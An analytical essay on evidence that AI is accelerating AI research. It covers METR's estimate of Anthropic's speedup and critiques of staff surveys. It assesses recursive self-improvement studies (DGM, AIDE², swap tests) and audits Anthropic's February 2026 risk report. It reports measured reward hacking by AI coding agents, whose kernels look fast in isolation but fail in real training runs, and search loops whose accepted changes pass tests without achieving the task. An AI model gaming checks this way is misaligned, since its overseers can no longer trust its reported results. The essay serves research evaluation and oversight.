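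Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. The agreement suggests that METR's arithmetic is right, but the two estimates share much of the same data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

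There is less evidence for other companies. OpenAI puts its own trend on the index at 16.4 points a year, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's trend. That is 17% faster, but the two trends cover different sets of models, and OpenAI could have been improving at 16.4 points a year all along. A fair test of acceleration would need OpenAI's earlier slope on the same version of the index.

Revenue is a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the early part of 2026. This total would have accelerated even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's growth rate had changed, because OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and Anthropic became a larger part of the total. The trend in an index that follows whichever company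 is ahead can steepen for the same reason.

Overall, the evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely. A factor of 2 is a reasonable central estimate for tasks that are easy to grade, but the public evidence can't rule out a much smaller speedup.

### The argument that AI is the cause

Four things have to be true for AI to be the main cause:

1. Anthropic's models are improving faster in general, not just on the tests in the index.
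2. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the improvement.
3. Other changes, such as more staff, more compute for experiments or a new training method, don't explain most of it either.
4. AI's help is large enough to explain it, and arrived early enough.

The finding about training compute means that any acceleration in total progress requires a larger one from other sources. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from using more training compute, and that half has continued at the same rate. For total progress to run at 1.9 times the old rate, the other half, from better algorithms, data and engineering, must run at 2.8 times its old rate ((1.9 − 0.5)/0.5). METR similarly argues that since progress depends on compute and has diminishing returns, a marked acceleration would probably take a remarkable increase in other inputs. Its team had not expected to find an acceleration,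 which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation of the result but is also a reason to look hard for ordinary causes.

An acceleration of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 times the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.18 times its old pace without AI's added help. Research acceleration, the pace with AI help divided by the pace without it, is then about 1.6 (1.9/1.18). Saying that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace credits it with the whole increase, which METR does not do. The ratio leaves out any AI help that Anthropic's researchers already had before October 2025.

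### Other explanations

**Compute for experiments.** METR's confident finding covers only training compute, not the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

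software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

For example, if AI doubles the effective amount of labor and the company also doubles its compute for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast. AI alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), which is 46% of the increase. The compute alone would have contributed 37%, and the remaining 17% comes from having both.

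Whether to credit AI for the extra compute depends on the question being asked. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra chips nor the extra ideas. But a government deciding whether to limit research compute would want to know how much progress depends on the chips. If AI's share is 50%, the calculation above gives a research acceleration of 1.3 instead of 1.6. If Anthropic's promised analysis includes figures for its experiment compute, they would help narrow this range.

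Hiring more staff may well have contributed to the acceleration, but the hiring would have to be enormous to explain all of it. In Tadepalli's model, doubling software progress through hiring alone would take 3.5 times as many equally productive researchers (2^(1/0.55)). METR saw data on headcount and on which employees contributed to which advances.

**New training methods and data.** AI progress has sped up before. Epoch AI found that two separate trends fit the data best on three of four measures, with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, improving two to three times as fast as other models. Other curves fit nearly as well, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration. Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies also began to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results, and to use more compute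 on each answer.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay, describes a similar change, in which the growth of time horizons rose from about 3-fold a year before 2024 to about 10-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale that is 2.1 times as fast, about the same as the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. The essay attributes the change to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown once this takes up a sizable fraction of companies' compute. A change in method can therefore double the pace for a year or two without AI doing any of the research. If a similar change began at Anthropic in late 2025, it could account for part of METR's result. Better data could also account for part of it, and METR's finding that data won't run short in the next year doesn't rule this out.

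**Larger models and tuning.** Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests two reasons to be cautious about Mythos Preview's high score. The model may have used more compute than Anthropic's trend predicts. If so, later models could fall back toward the old pace. Anthropic may also tune its models more to its internal benchmarks than to Epoch AI's. METR's data on training compute resolve the first concern for the period as a whole. The second concern is harder to dismiss because the 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own index. An outside group could test for tuning by running the unreleased models on new tasks.

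### Did AI's help come early enough?

The acceleration dates from October 2025, but Claude took on much of its research role later. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that by September 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. The low starting figure makes AI an unlikely explanation for most of the early acceleration, but it doesn't rule out an effect in 2025, because AI can help researchers without leading any of the work.

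A passage that andsoitis posted on Hacker News, apparently from an April 2026 Anthropic assessment, attributes an earlier jump in capability to "specific human research advances" made without meaningful help from the models of the time. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

The 80% therefore applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year. If AI's share of the extra speed rose steadily from 20% to 80% over the year, and the extra speed stayed constant, AI caused half of the year's extra progress. The argument also assumes that, because something other than AI sped up research at first and AI now causes most of the acceleration, the effect of the earlier cause has faded. METR may have seen evidence of this, but the public can't check it.

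### Why staff report a 12-fold gain

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's.

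METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate for the work people had in mind, the rate of progress might only double, because some tasks don't get faster, extra labor is less useful without extra experiments, and part of the progress comes from training compute. The table uses Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55 for labor, keeps compute for experiments fixed, and assumes training compute provides half of all progress.

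| Share of work that AI speeds up 12-fold | Effective labor | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The two figures also have different baselines. Employees compare working with AI to working without it, while METR compares Anthropic's pace with its pace in 2024 and 2025, when its researchers already used some AI.

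People may also be reporting how much faster they work, when the useful measure is the value of what they produce. METR (2026) asked AI users about both in a separate survey. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Someone who finishes three minor analyses in the time one used to take has tripled their speed, but may have added little value if only one was worth doing.

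Questions about productivity are also often vague. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, interpreted the claim strictly in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under this interpretation, AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee, without AI, do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

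Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, a higher estimate than many skeptics would accept. Kwa started from Anthropic's figure that its staff merge eight times as much code as before, and assumed that each line is as good as it used to be. If coding took half of a researcher's time, and each unit of research needed a fixed amount of both coding and other work, instant coding could at most double the output of research and of code. An eightfold rise in code suggests that other work limits output less rigidly than that.

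Others at METR disagree with Kwa. One person who replied to Kwa's post offers a different explanation based on their job. Easier coding lets their team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. In that case, the extra lines of code would be worth much less than the old ones, and the eightfold figure would be weak evidence about research.

### How forecasters used the result

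Many forecasters treated METR's assessment as evidence that highly capable AI would come sooner. On November 10, five days after METR published it, the AI Futures Project released its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given this no more than a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their main evidence was the estimated speedup at one company.

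A faster but constant pace could account for much of that change. In November 2026, the start of 2029 was about 26 months away. At 1.9 times the expected speed, the same progress would take under 14 months and finish around the end of 2027. However, this calculation counts some of the acceleration twice if the earlier forecast already assumed AI would speed up research. It also treats one company's gain on well-specified tasks as a gain in everything an AI researcher needs to do.

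Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data instead and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line from zero in January 2026 to 26% in September would not reach 100% until the second half of 2028. Todd's dates require the rise to get steeper, as it would if each generation of Claude made the next one easier to build.

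## Testing whether improvement feeds on itself

Researchers can test whether each generation of a small AI system makes the next one easier to build. For example, they can run an AI agent that rewrites its own code over many rounds and keeps the changes that raise its score. A full run can take as little as a few days, so researchers can repeat it or change one part and keep the rest the same. They can't do this with a whole company's research, because nobody can rerun a year at Anthropic with an older version of Claude.

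### Five claims and their evidence

Chen, Zhu and Zheng call the part of the system that proposes changes the **improver**. For the product claim and the four process claims introduced earlier, they specify the evidence a paper needs:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the first one | Scores for both on held-out tasks, with equal budgets and an independent grader | A higher score on the tasks that guided the search |
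| Accumulation | Gains build up over the rounds | Held-out scores for successive rounds, on the same tasks | One held-out test at the end |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when somebody runs it again | Held-out results from at least two complete runs, and how much they vary | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test (explained below) | A better final product |
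| Compounding | The gains in the improver are themselves growing | A series of swap tests, with the total cost | Scores that rise faster and faster |

Several experiments show how good search scores can hide a failure. ECG-RSI, a system for reading electrocardiograms, cut its error rate on the tasks that guided it from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the gain shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then to 0.38, and results on three of them got worse in the last round. For MedForge-RSI, which detects faked medical images, the best result from a single run often didn't hold up in repeat runs. In a robotics experiment, every accepted change had passed a series of tests, but after 123 rounds the robot had never completed its target task.

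### Why a rising curve can't show a better improver

Suppose a system gains 0.1 in an early round and 0.8 in a later one. The improver may have become better, or the system may have reached a point where improvements are easier to find. Both the system and the improver changed between the two rounds, so the run can't show which explanation is right.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two versions of a system, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver, early or late, adds 0.1 on average when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. The table compares their example with the opposite case, in which only the improver matters.

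| Starting system | Improver | Gain if only the system matters | Gain if only the improver matters | Seen in an ordinary run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Earlier | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| A | Later | 0.1 | 0.8 | No |
| B | Earlier | 0.8 | 0.1 | No |
| B | Later | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |

The two cases match in both rows that are observable in an ordinary run. Comparing only systems with equal scores doesn't help, because A and B already have the same score.

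Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove more generally that if the state of the system completely determines which improver acts on it, no number of ordinary runs can reveal the improver's effect. Real loops involve chance, so two runs may occasionally reach the same system with different improvers, which would provide some information. But loops that change their improver only through their own accepted edits come close to the case where ordinary runs reveal nothing.

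Slowing progress isn't evidence against a better improver, because gains may shrink simply as the system approaches the highest possible score.

### The swap test

A swap test fills in the missing rows of the table:

1. Make identical copies of one starting system.
2. Let the earlier improver work on one copy and the later improver on another, with the same budget.
3. Test the resulting systems on held-out tasks.
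4. Repeat the process and compare the averages, because each run involves luck.

MetaRSI's developers did this with two copies of a released AI system. Their original improver added 4.9 points, and the updated one added 7.2.

The copies have to be identical in everything except the improver. Two experiments that resemble swap tests did not meet this condition. SwarmRSI carried pieces of earlier solutions into the new tasks, and Hyperagents moved the task-solving agent along with the improver. In both cases the later improver may have had a head start.

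The result also applies only to the conditions tested. An early system called STOP rewrites the program it uses to improve other programs. The rewritten program was better than the original with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

Swap tests take a lot of running time because each data point is a complete run. Suppose that the final scores of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.01. A researcher then needs about 16 runs with each of two improvers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 between them at the usual 5% significance level. If each run takes four days, the 32 runs take 128 days of running time, although they can go in parallel.

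Finding a better improver may take more resources than the improver saves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design and recommends counting total resource use separately from the equal-budget comparison. For example, an improver that took 5,000 chip-hours to find and saves 50 chip-hours per use recovers that compute only after 100 uses.

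To test for compounding, researchers would compare several generations of improvers from the same starting point. If three successive improvers added 4, 6 and 9 points, the improvement from one generation to the next would be growing. If they added 4, 6 and 7, each improver would still beat the last, but with diminishing returns.

### Freezing the improver, and plain search

Researchers more often run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one. This tests whether letting the improver change leads to better results over a full run, which may be all a developer needs to know. But the two runs soon contain different systems, so a difference in their results doesn't establish that the later improver is better.

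For example, the system and the improver may share code, and an edit to that code could move the system from version A to version B above. The run with the changing improver would then gain 0.8 in its next round, while the run with the fixed improver, still at A, would gain 0.1. The two improvers would still do equally well from the same starting point.

Researchers can also test whether the loop works better than ordinary search. They can give the original system the same budget as the loop to try more solutions, or let the original improver make the same number of proposals. If ordinary search does as well, the loop may still have produced a good system, but the recursion added nothing.

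A claim that two methods had equal budgets should specify which quantity was equal, because methods that make the same number of proposals can use very different amounts of chip time. Failed versions, tests and human work also count toward the total budget. In the robotics experiment, people made about two repairs to the surrounding software for every change the loop accepted.

### How often researchers run these tests

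Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 papers posted by October 17, 2026, more than half of them since the start of September. Of these, 114 reported an experiment with a working improvement loop, and 90 of those called their own system or loop RSI. This is the evidence the 90 reported:

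| Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Any test beyond the tasks used in development | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| A test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A baseline with an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Tests of the results of two or more complete runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Tests across rounds, among studies claiming accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| A same-start, equal-budget test, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

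Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a relevant comparison. Four ran a full swap test, three started from the same system but didn't state equal budgets, seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator. The proposed method came out ahead in 22 of the 23. The exception was STOP, which ran a full swap test but whose results depended on the model.

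The percentages for held-out tests are probably too high. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and no human checked most of its answers individually. For 30 randomly chosen studies, a human coded the papers independently, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. This sample included 22 studies that called their own system RSI and met the final criteria. Of these, 45% (about ten studies) had tested on tasks unused for selection, compared with 60% in the census, and 14% (about three studies) had tested the results of repeated runs, compared with 22%. The exact shares are uncertain because the counts are so small.

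The figure of 4 in 26 is more reliable, because a separate coder reviewed all the improver comparisons without seeing the earlier codes. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper stated equal budgets. If equal budgets were not required, the count would be 7 in 26. The census also covers only what papers report, so a missing test does not count as a failure. AI companies may have run experiments they haven't published.

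### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) summarizes published results from the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), one of the best-known systems of this kind. DGM starts with a coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a change and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The agent's underlying language model stays fixed. DGM's changes included viewing only part of a file at a time and writing several possible fixes before choosing one.

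DGM uses the same agent to solve tasks and to improve itself. Both jobs consist of writing code, so a better coder is plausibly also a better improver. However, Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite research on similar agents in which an agent's own score could diverge from how well its descendants did.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20% | 50% |
| Polyglot (coding in several languages), staged set of 50 tasks | 14% | 38% |
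| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after a search guided by SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, after a search guided by Polyglot | 20% | 24.5% |

These results support the claim of a better product. The strongest evidence is that an agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as one developed on Polyglot. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench produced a much smaller gain of 4.5 points. The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was also about a third smaller than on the 50 tasks that guided the search, as one would expect if some of the improvement was specific to those tasks.

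DGM's developers also ran the search with a frozen improver. The best agent reached 39% on SWE-bench and 28% on the 50 Polyglot tasks, so a fixed improver produced about 60% of the full gain on each benchmark. Letting the improver change may have produced the rest. On Polyglot, though, the two versions differed by only five tasks, and Li and colleagues report single figures without a range for repeated runs.

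Another result comes closer to measuring the improver's own skill. In the SWE-bench experiment, 51.3% of the new agents in the full version could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the improver was frozen. This suggests that changing the improver helped it produce working successors. However, the improvers in the two runs edited different agents, so the comparison isn't a swap test.

The archive mattered more than changes to the improver. Without it, the best agent reached only 23% on SWE-bench and made no progress on the 50 Polyglot tasks. People designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and DGM couldn't change either. The published figures are good evidence that the search produced a better product and suggestive evidence that it produced a better improver. They cover only the start and end of the search, so they don't establish accumulation or repeatability, and don't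 test compounding.

### AIDE²

The company Weco AI announced AIDE² on July 14, 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) called it the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement and reported that it had beaten two years of hand-tuning in eight days. Weco's researchers published a full paper in September.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on problems in machine learning, algorithm design and AI agent design, with a fixed dollar budget for each problem. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions do better on data the agent can't see. In the main run, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites,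 and the score used for selection rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

During that run, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting. Weco's staff had developed this agent over two years, and it didn't change during the run. The main run therefore shows a fixed improver working on another agent of a similar design. The eight days also didn't replace the two years of human work, because they depended on the agent that work had produced.

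#### A better product

Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. The table gives the averages, with one standard error:

| Benchmark | Original agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest puzzles) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
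| FML-Bench (machine-learning research, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent is clearly better than the original on the first three benchmarks. It is probably better on WeatherBench 2 as well, but that result comes from three runs of a single task. It clearly beats the human-built agent only on ALE-Bench. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are small enough to be noise, so "matched or beat" is a fair description, but "beat" alone is too strong.

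All the agents had equal limits on each benchmark, so a larger budget doesn't explain the gains. But the final agent used its budget more efficiently by replacing the full history of earlier attempts with a short summary, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller and left more money for further attempts. These savings can't fully explain the gains, because the agent also improved on FML-Bench, which limited the number of steps instead of cost. The agent also alternated between several search strategies instead of always refining the best solution so far.

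Srikanth and colleagues don't report a run that used the search budget differently, for example to make 99 separate rewrites of the original agent. Without such a run, it isn't clear how much building each rewrite on the last contributed to the final agent.

The measured rate of reward hacking also fell, from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, on kernel-writing tasks that hadn't guided the search. (The Innermost Loop gave the July figures as 63% and 34%.) A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was faster in isolation but crashed in a real training run or kept less than half of its speedup there. Legitimate but fragile kernels can fail in the same way, as FastKernels showed, so the fall may partly reflect more reliable code. The final agent's rate was also below the human-built agent's 39%, but with 38 test cases, the difference is only three cases.

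#### Accumulation and repeatability

The evidence for accumulation is mixed. After step 47, AIDE² accepted two more rewrites and the selection score kept rising, but only one of the four outside benchmarks, ALE-Bench, improved clearly. Part of the rise in the selection score may come from a patch in the final agent. One task's scoring script gave no credit for any test case if a single case failed. The patch legitimately fixes this, but it could raise an agent's score without making its solutions better.

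Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. These counts are weak evidence of repeatability, because a search through 99 useless changes would accept about four on average, according to the null-loop calculation described earlier. Even the main run's seven would occur by luck in about one run in nine. The main run is convincing because of its results on outside benchmarks, and Srikanth and colleagues don't report such results for the other two runs.

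#### The improver

Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test, which they call an "ignition test", to find out whether AIDE² had produced a better improver. All six runs started from the step-47 agent and lasted 50 steps. In three runs, that agent rewrote its own code, and in the other three, the human-built agent rewrote it.

The average final scores were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. Srikanth and colleagues consider even differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, so this is effectively a tie. The step-47 agent may have been faster, since it got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. With three runs of each agent, the researchers call this result inconclusive. They also measured it only on the tasks used for selection, not on a held-out test.

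The test makes a very large advantage for the step-47 agent less likely, even though that agent was much better than the human-built one at programming puzzles. But the starting point may have hidden a smaller advantage. All six runs began with an agent that AIDE² had already improved five times, and both averages ended close to the 0.778 that the main run had reached. If there was little left to gain on these tasks, a better improver could have gained only slightly more than a worse one. Starting all six runs from the original agent would have left more room for a difference to appear.

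Srikanth and colleagues don't claim to have found a better improver, so AIDE² isn't among the 26 studies in the census that make that claim. It is one of only six RSI studies in the census with a same-start, equal-budget comparison. Its results support the claim of a better product and, less strongly, the claim of accumulation. The claims of repeatability and a better improver remain open, and testing for compounding would take several more generations of the same expensive experiment.

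## Stating a claim and letting others check it

Srikanth and colleagues acknowledged that their swap test was inconclusive. Other people often leave out such limits when they describe a result, and a standard list of details makes these omissions easier to notice.

### A template for a scoped claim

The example is AlphaEvolve's kernel for training Gemini.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
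| Change | What is different from before | The rule for dividing matrices into tiles |
| Author | Which AI system made the change, and what people did | AlphaEvolve wrote the rule; engineers supplied the starting program and the test |
| Baseline | What the new version replaced | A rule written by Google's experts |
| Workload | The inputs and hardware | Matrix shapes the kernel's users needed, on Google's TPUs |
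| Metric | What somebody measured | Average speed of the kernel |
| Uncertainty | The result and its range | 23% faster, with no range |
| Period | When the result held | Announced in May 2025, with no measurement dates |
| Level | Operation, service, general capability or pace of research | One operation |
| Not tested | The nearest claims the evidence doesn't cover | Later Gemini models, other chips, the pace of research |

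A headline can't hold all nine items, but it should at least make the level and the baseline clear. The rest can go in the text below.

### Three claims rewritten

**A kernel.** In a blog post about Claude Opus 4.6, the company SmarterX described a result on a kernel-optimization benchmark as "the speed at which Opus 4.6 can complete work", and gave it as 427x. A scoped version would be:

> On a kernel-optimization benchmark, code written by Claude Opus 4.6 ran 427 times as fast as the code it started from.

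The rewrite removes "the speed at which Opus 4.6 can complete work" because the benchmark times the finished code, not the model. A model could take a week to write a kernel that runs 427 times as fast. The rewrite also adds the baseline. According to SmarterX, a 300-fold speedup on this benchmark represents 40 hours of human work, so Claude's kernel would be about 1.4 times as fast (427/300) as one a person had worked on for 40 hours. A full claim would also include the chip, the input sizes and the number of attempts.

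**A service.** Anthropic's report of Claude's 800 API fixes could easily become the invented headline "Claude makes Anthropic's API 1,000 times more reliable". A scoped version would be:

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude, overseen by an engineer, shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of 1,000.

The claim should not use "more reliable" because that covers every kind of failure, and this kind may have been rare. It should also drop "makes", which suggests a lasting effect and leaves out the engineer.

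**The pace of research.** "AI is now building AI twice as fast" is a heading used by Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an account of METR's November assessment. A scoped version would be:

> Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the extra speed in October 2026 to AI.

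The rewrite drops "AI is building AI" because people still direct the research and METR studied one company. "Twice as fast" needs a baseline, since a reader could take it to mean twice as fast as human researchers. The rewrite puts the cause in a separate sentence because the evidence for it is weaker and mostly redacted. The text under Rodriguez's heading does state most of these limits, including METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to tasks that are easy to measure.

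The date matters because the estimate has changed quickly. Zvi notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, six weeks before METR estimated 1.9.

### How much outsiders can check

Open code and data allow the most scrutiny. Outsiders could examine Sakana's kernels, and the company had to correct its claims within days. Rerunning a whole search is harder, because it can take thousands of agent-hours and the model's developer may have retired it.

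Outsiders can mostly check only whether a company's own figures are consistent with each other. For example, they can calculate what share of Gemini's training time the AlphaEvolve kernel must have taken, but they can't time the training run.

An outside reviewer with confidential access can check much more, but readers then have to trust the reviewer, so they need to know who pays the reviewer and who controls publication. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

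When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Under such terms, readers can't tell whether a company has suppressed its worst reviews. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if the review never appeared. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. It redacted a great deal of the November assessment, but METR could tell readers that it had.

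### A worked audit: the February 2026 risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from AI models automating research and development was "very low". It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to automate all the work involved.

Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence, and the model scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

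The survey asked whether better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought this more likely than not. The respondents estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from May, identified several problems:

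- **The answer options were too coarse.** The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have produced a unanimous "unlikely", and a 40% chance is far from a very low risk.
- **Anthropic questioned only some of the answers.** Five people at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody followed up with the other 11. If three people had mistakenly given a high answer and three a low one, this procedure would have corrected only the high ones. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.
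- **One answer was missing.** One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one person who didn't answer the question.
- **The wording pointed toward a "no".** The table containing the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
- **The sample was small.** Even if 16 randomly chosen people had all said no, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed (with 95% confidence, since 0.83^16 is about 0.05).
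- **People judge AI's effect on their work badly.** METR's 2025 trial, in which developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, made it doubt that these respondents could do better.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which even a perfect survey would not have filled. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for example by doing all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic's evidence was mainly about replacement, although its recommendations for the industry covered systems that "dramatically accelerate" research.

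METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months of public use, during which there was no credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. An audit can therefore reject an argument but accept its conclusion, and readers need to know both results.

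#### What changed afterwards

METR published two versions of its review. In the second, it said it expected two corrections to Anthropic's report, one disclosing the missing answer and one specifying that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software. METR recommended that future surveys have more respondents, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also asked for indicators that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. Anthropic gave METR data on both for the November assessment.

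That assessment also casts doubt on Anthropic's low-confidence statement in the February report that its progress had been relatively steady over the past year or so. METR now dates the acceleration from October 2025, four months before the report. Anthropic may have been unable to detect the change with only a few months of data, so its failure to see an acceleration was weak evidence that there was none.

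### Who should bear the burden of proof

The February survey doesn't establish that AI had doubled the pace of research, because its median gain of 100% was a guess about individual productivity. Its answers about replacing a researcher don't rule out a large acceleration either. A critic quoted by LessWrong user wunan made both points about similar self-reports. The critic suspected that the reported gains were inflated, but also thought the company had offered "very little evidence ruling out imminent dramatic AI R&D acceleration".

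To claim that progress has sped up, an analyst needs a confidence interval for the speedup factor that lies entirely above 1. The interval must lie entirely below 2 to support a claim that the rate of progress hasn't doubled.

| 95% confidence interval for the speedup | Supports "it has sped up"? | Supports "it has at least doubled"? | Supports "it has not doubled"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 2.6 | No | No | No |
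| 1.2 to 1.6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1.5 to 2.8 (Anthropic's index) | Yes | No | No |
| 2.2 to 3.0 | Yes | Yes | No |

METR's follow-up to its 2025 developer trial doesn't establish that AI speeds developers up, but it is evidence against a doubling of speed on the tasks in the study. METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. That interval corresponds to working between 0.92 and 1.6 times as fast, which includes no change but not a doubling. METR warns that the true speedup could be much higher for the developers and tasks that the study missed.

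A safety decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost C, and that failing to have necessary ones costs L. If *p* is the probability that AI has crossed the danger threshold, the safeguards are worth having when

p > C / (C + L)

If L is nine times C, a company should act once *p* exceeds 10%. A survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" can't help with that decision, because that answer doesn't show whether *p* is above 10%.

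An AI company should carry the burden of proof for both kinds of claim, mainly because it has the data. It also has reasons to overstate or understate its progress, since reporting fast progress may attract investors but may also trigger expensive safeguards.

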